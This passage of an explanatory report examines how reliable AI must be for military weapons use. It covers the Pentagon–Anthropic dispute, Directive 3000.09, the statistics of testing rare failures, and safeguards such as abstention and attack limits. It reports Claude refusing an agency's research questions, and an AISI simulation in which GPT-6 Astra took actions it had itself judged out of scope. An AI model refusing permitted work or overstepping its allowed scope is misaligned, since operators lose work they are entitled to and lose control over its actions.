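The Pentagon also called Claude unreliable, but its concern was that the model might refuse to cooperate during a mission and that people could die as a result. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary of the appeals ruling, says the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the court also relied on the company's theoretical ability to send out updates.

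The evidence about the operation is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation. Stanciuc describes a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation already under way. Anthropic may have seen this as a question about the contract, while the Pentagon may have seen it as an objection to the operation.

Anthropic was therefore worried that a weapon would attack when it shouldn't, while the Pentagon was worried that a model would refuse lawful orders. A single reliability score would hide the difference between these errors. If two models were each tested on 1,000 lawful orders and 1,000 scenes in which they must not attack, the first might refuse 100 orders and attack in 1 scene, while the second might refuse 2 orders and attack in 20 scenes. The second would make fewer mistakes overall, 22 against 101, but 20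 times as many wrongful attacks. A standard that both sides could use would need a separate limit for each kind of error.

The standard would also need to define the task, the conditions and the unit of counting. The effect of a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 depends on what is counted. If the rate applies to each target attacked, a force that strikes 1,000 targets a day would hit a wrong one about every ten days. If it applies to each harmless object the camera sees, a drone that passes 980 such objects on a mission would wrongly report at least one on about one mission in eleven.

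Amodei's statement doesn't set a maximum failure rate. Neither does "any lawful use", because the laws of war require attackers to take feasible precautions but don't set a permitted error rate. Commanders might lawfully use a weapon in an empty stretch of sea but not in a town.

If the two sides agreed on a standard, an independent tester could determine whether Claude was reliable enough for a particular weapon, but this would resolve only part of the dispute. Blanche's argument about authority would be the same even if Claude never made a mistake, and Anthropic would still want oversight. The appeals court asked whether Hegseth's judgement of the risk was reasonable, without choosing a standard of reliability, and left the balancing of risks to him and the president.

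### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. The current public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every attack. When the Pentagon released the text, an official told Breaking Defense that it did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system.

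The directive requires realistic testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an adaptive enemy and keep the probability and consequences of failures low. The weapon must also complete its attacks within limits of time and area that match the intentions of the commander and operator, or else break off or ask the operator for more input. This last requirement covers misread instructions as well as platform fallibility. In the colonel's north road case, however, drones that fired on ambulances before 0600 would have been within the limits of both time and area.

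The directive's policy section sets no numerical threshold for "sufficient confidence." It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing the development of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, which could provide the missing standard. Michael, the official who called Anthropic a supply-chain risk, now holds that post.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before units receive them. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. Some weapons are exempt from these approvals, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks by missiles or other objects.

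The directive leaves out much of the software in this field. It excludes cyber capabilities, so it would not cover an agent that attacks computer networks. It also excludes systems that are not weapons, which probably include decision-support software such as Maven. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of software from sensor to strike as a weapon system. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI. The directive does make the Pentagon's chief AI office responsible for issuing such guidance.

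On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and required a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version.

In April, the Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing current systems, so this does not contradict what the doctrine says about future ones. If the official is right, Anthropic's exception for weapons would not have blocked anything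 the Pentagon was doing with AI at the time.

### Thirty thousand trials without a failure

If the two sides agreed on a maximum failure rate of 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure (by the rule of three) to show at 95 per cent confidence that the weapon's rate is lower. At 100 trials a day, this would take 300 days. If the weapon failed once, they would need about 47,000 trials in total, and if it failed twice, about 63,000.

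A weapon that only just meets the standard will almost certainly not pass. Even a weapon that fails once in 20,000 trials, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. At one failure in 100,000, the chance rises to 74 per cent. The maker therefore has to build a weapon far more reliable than the standard requires, or run many more trials.

The trials must also resemble the weapon's intended use. If 300 of the 30,000 trials took place in fog, they show only that the failure rate in fog is below about 1 in 100. That hardly matters if the army uses the weapon in a desert, where fog is rare. But if the army sends it somewhere with fog a third of the time, the results are compatible with a failure on one mission in 300, more than 30 times the permitted rate. Testers could run more trials in fog, but only if they knew beforehand that fog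 would matter.

A software update causes a similar problem. Retraining changes many of the numbers inside a model at once, so an update that teaches it to recognise a new tank can also change how it labels a bus. Waymo's school bus errors began with an update of this kind. Trials of the old version are evidence about the new one only to the extent that the two behave alike.

Engineers don't always have to repeat the trials for a new version of the software. They can run the old and new versions on recordings from the earlier trials and examine every case where the answers differ. If the versions disagree on 50 of 30,000 recordings, people can check all 50 in a day or two. This works well for software that labels pictures, but less well for a drone that chooses its own route, because the new version would have flown somewhere else and seen things that the old recordings don't contain.

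Frequent updates make reliability harder to test. A weapon revised every 90 days, as the Maven Smart System was, would change three times during a 300-day trial.

### Testing capacity since 2025

The Pentagon's operational test office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, and Directive 3000.09 makes it responsible for realistic test standards for autonomous weapons. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office cut to 46 people, about half its previous staff. The armed services carry out most tests, so the cut need not have halved the number of trials. But fewer people outside the services can now question a test plan or notice, for example, that every test flight took place in good weather.

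Two memos from September 2026 put more weight on speed. One, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, covers weapons that defend against drones. It allows interim approvals when tests suggest a low or manageable risk, and says that legal reviews should take no more than ten days. It also forbids the services to repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Avoiding duplicate reviews frees testers for other work. The danger is that somebody may have to decide whether an update or a new theatre is a material change before anyone has tested its effects.

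The other memo created Project Agincourt, which prepares for a possible command for autonomous warfare. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the project includes a new way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. The group also expects a military task force for autonomous warfare to handle operational testing. Units that test early and often may find faults that a slow, formal trial would miss, as happened with Maven. But they also have a stake in the result, which is a good reason for an outside office to check it.

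### Whether later generations will be reliable enough

Optimists expect better data and more testing to solve the problem. Amodei's offer of joint research suggests Anthropic at least thinks reliability can improve. Optimists can point to Waymo's crash record and to the engineers who retrained Maven's models overnight for Ukraine. In both cases, people found particular mistakes and fixed them. But an army may never find out that it struck the wrong house, and its enemy will look for situations missing from the training data. Better recognition also would not have kept GPT-6 Astra within its scope in AISI's simulation, since the model sometimes identified an action as out of scope and took it anyway.

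A more cautious view is that AI can become reliable enough only in narrow settings. A system that defends a ship from missiles in open water has one kind of target and few bystanders, so testers can cover a large share of the situations it will meet. The directive's exemptions for supervised defensive systems fit this view. But Patriot had a narrow defensive task in 2003 and still shot down two friendly aircraft. Armies are also tempted to use a successful system for more than its original task. Weapons with narrow tasks will probably become reliable first, but they still need thorough testing and limits that people follow.

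Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, thinks the design of generative models makes them unsuited to such uses. Safety engineers normally begin by defining what a machine is for and listing the ways it could cause harm, then show that each is unlikely enough. This is very difficult to do for a general-purpose language model, because it accepts almost any input and can produce almost any text. On this view, a larger model may make fewer mistakes, but engineers may still be no better able to rule out serious ones.

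The argument is persuasive against giving a general-purpose model control of a weapon, but weaker against a model with a small role, such as turning a spoken order into a six-field form that a separate program checks. Engineers can list the possible values of those fields even if they can't list everything the model might write. A low measured failure rate would also be some evidence of reliability without a full explanation of the model, as it is for human pilots. Many of the failures in Gaza and Ukraine would still have happened under a ban on generative models, because neither Lavender, which rated people, nor the drone in Zaporizhzhia, which looked for types of object, used one.

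Others hold that human judgement must remain part of any decision to kill, whatever the error rate. They argue that, besides identifying the target, somebody has to weigh the military advantage against the expected harm to civilians, recognise when an order no longer makes sense, and answer for the result.

The usual reply is that people also kill the wrong targets. People approved the strike that hit the Minab school, and Patriot's crew fired on the Tornado. If human decisions led to 40 wrongful attacks in 1,000 and a machine's to 10, insisting on human decisions would cause 30 extra wrongful attacks. Anyone who cares only about the number of victims should then prefer the machine. People who think a human must be answerable for each death can accept these figures and still object, so no test will settle the disagreement between the two groups.

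The reply is right that weapons don't need to be perfect, and judging them against people could make the standard much easier to meet. If people doing the same task err once in 50 decisions, showing that a machine does no worse takes about 150 trials without a failure, compared with 30,000 for a rate of 1 in 10,000. But the army would first have to measure its own people's errors under the same conditions, and hardly any such figures are public. An average error rate also doesn't show the shared failures that Scharre warned about. Keeping a person in the decision doesn't guarantee judgement, as the reported 20-second reviews of Lavender's names show. For human review to be more than a formality, people need enough time and independent information to reject the machine's recommendation.

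The UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons deal with the same question. They fall under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. A group of government experts has been drafting elements of a possible agreement and was due to report to the convention's review conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026. Its 2025 draft would ban autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully and require human judgement and control over the rest, but it set no maximum error rate. By the start of November, the talks had not produced a binding treaty.

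### Confidence, abstention, checks and limits

Engineers can make an unreliable model less dangerous in several ways without waiting for a better one. The simplest is to correct its confidence scores. They compare the scores with the model's accuracy on labelled examples it has not seen before, then adjust them to match. If the model is right only 70 per cent of the time when its score is 90 per cent, the corrected score is 70 per cent. The correction does not make the answers more accurate, but an officer can use the new scores to decide which answers to doubt.

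The correction is valid only for conditions like those of the examples it is based on. The Air Force's experimental targeting system kept reporting high confidence when its accuracy collapsed after a change of sensor, and a correction based on the old sensor would not have revealed the problem. Very high confidence also takes many test cases to verify. To check that reports marked 99.99 per cent are wrong no more than once in 10,000, testers again need about 30,000 of them with no errors.

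A system with useful confidence scores can abstain when it is unsure. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 objects and gets 50 wrong. If it passes the 300 it is least sure about to an analyst, and these include 40 of the 50 mistakes, it gets only 10 of the other 700 wrong. Its error rate falls from 5 to 1.4 per cent. But if its confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the 300 would include only about 15 of the mistakes, and the error rate on the rest would still be 5 per cent, even though the analyst had 300 objects to check.

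The Pentagon's complaint also applies to abstention, because a weapon that holds fire when uncertain will sometimes fail to protect the people who depend on it. The directive already accepts some of this risk by requiring weapons to break off or request input when they can't stay within their limits. Developers could at least agree with commanders before a mission on when the model should abstain, and report how often it does. A drone without a radio link can't request input, so its programmers must decide whether it should return, land or destroy itself somewhere harmless. An enemy who learns what makes a weapon uncertain can create those conditions to defend against it.

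Testing two checks separately can replace the 30,000 trials only if one check's misses have nothing to do with the other's. With unrelated misses, if each check misses 1 wrong target in 100, only 1 in 10,000 gets past both, and confirming each check's miss rate takes only about 300 trials. But if a tenth of the wrong targets the first check misses are bound to get past the second too, about 1 in 900 gets past both. To find out how often the two fail together, testers have to run them together, and for a rate of 1 in 10,000 that takes most of the 30,000 trials.

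Checks are more likely to be independent if they use different evidence, as a radar and a camera do. Asking a second language model trained on much the same text may add little, and so may asking a model to review its own answer.

Fixed limits on area, time and types of target are the most useful remedy when a model ignores its instructions. They restrict the damage rather than the error rate, although a smaller area also leaves fewer situations to test. The number of attacks could be limited too. If a flaw makes every drone in a fleet of 500 mistake buses for lorries, the fleet could hit hundreds of buses before anyone notices. A rule that stops the fleet after 20 attacks, until somebody has examined the results, would limit the damage to 20 buses. The delay could lose a battle, and enforcing the rule would require a radio link or a small first wave of drones. Someone would also have to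 be able to find out what the first 20 drones hit.
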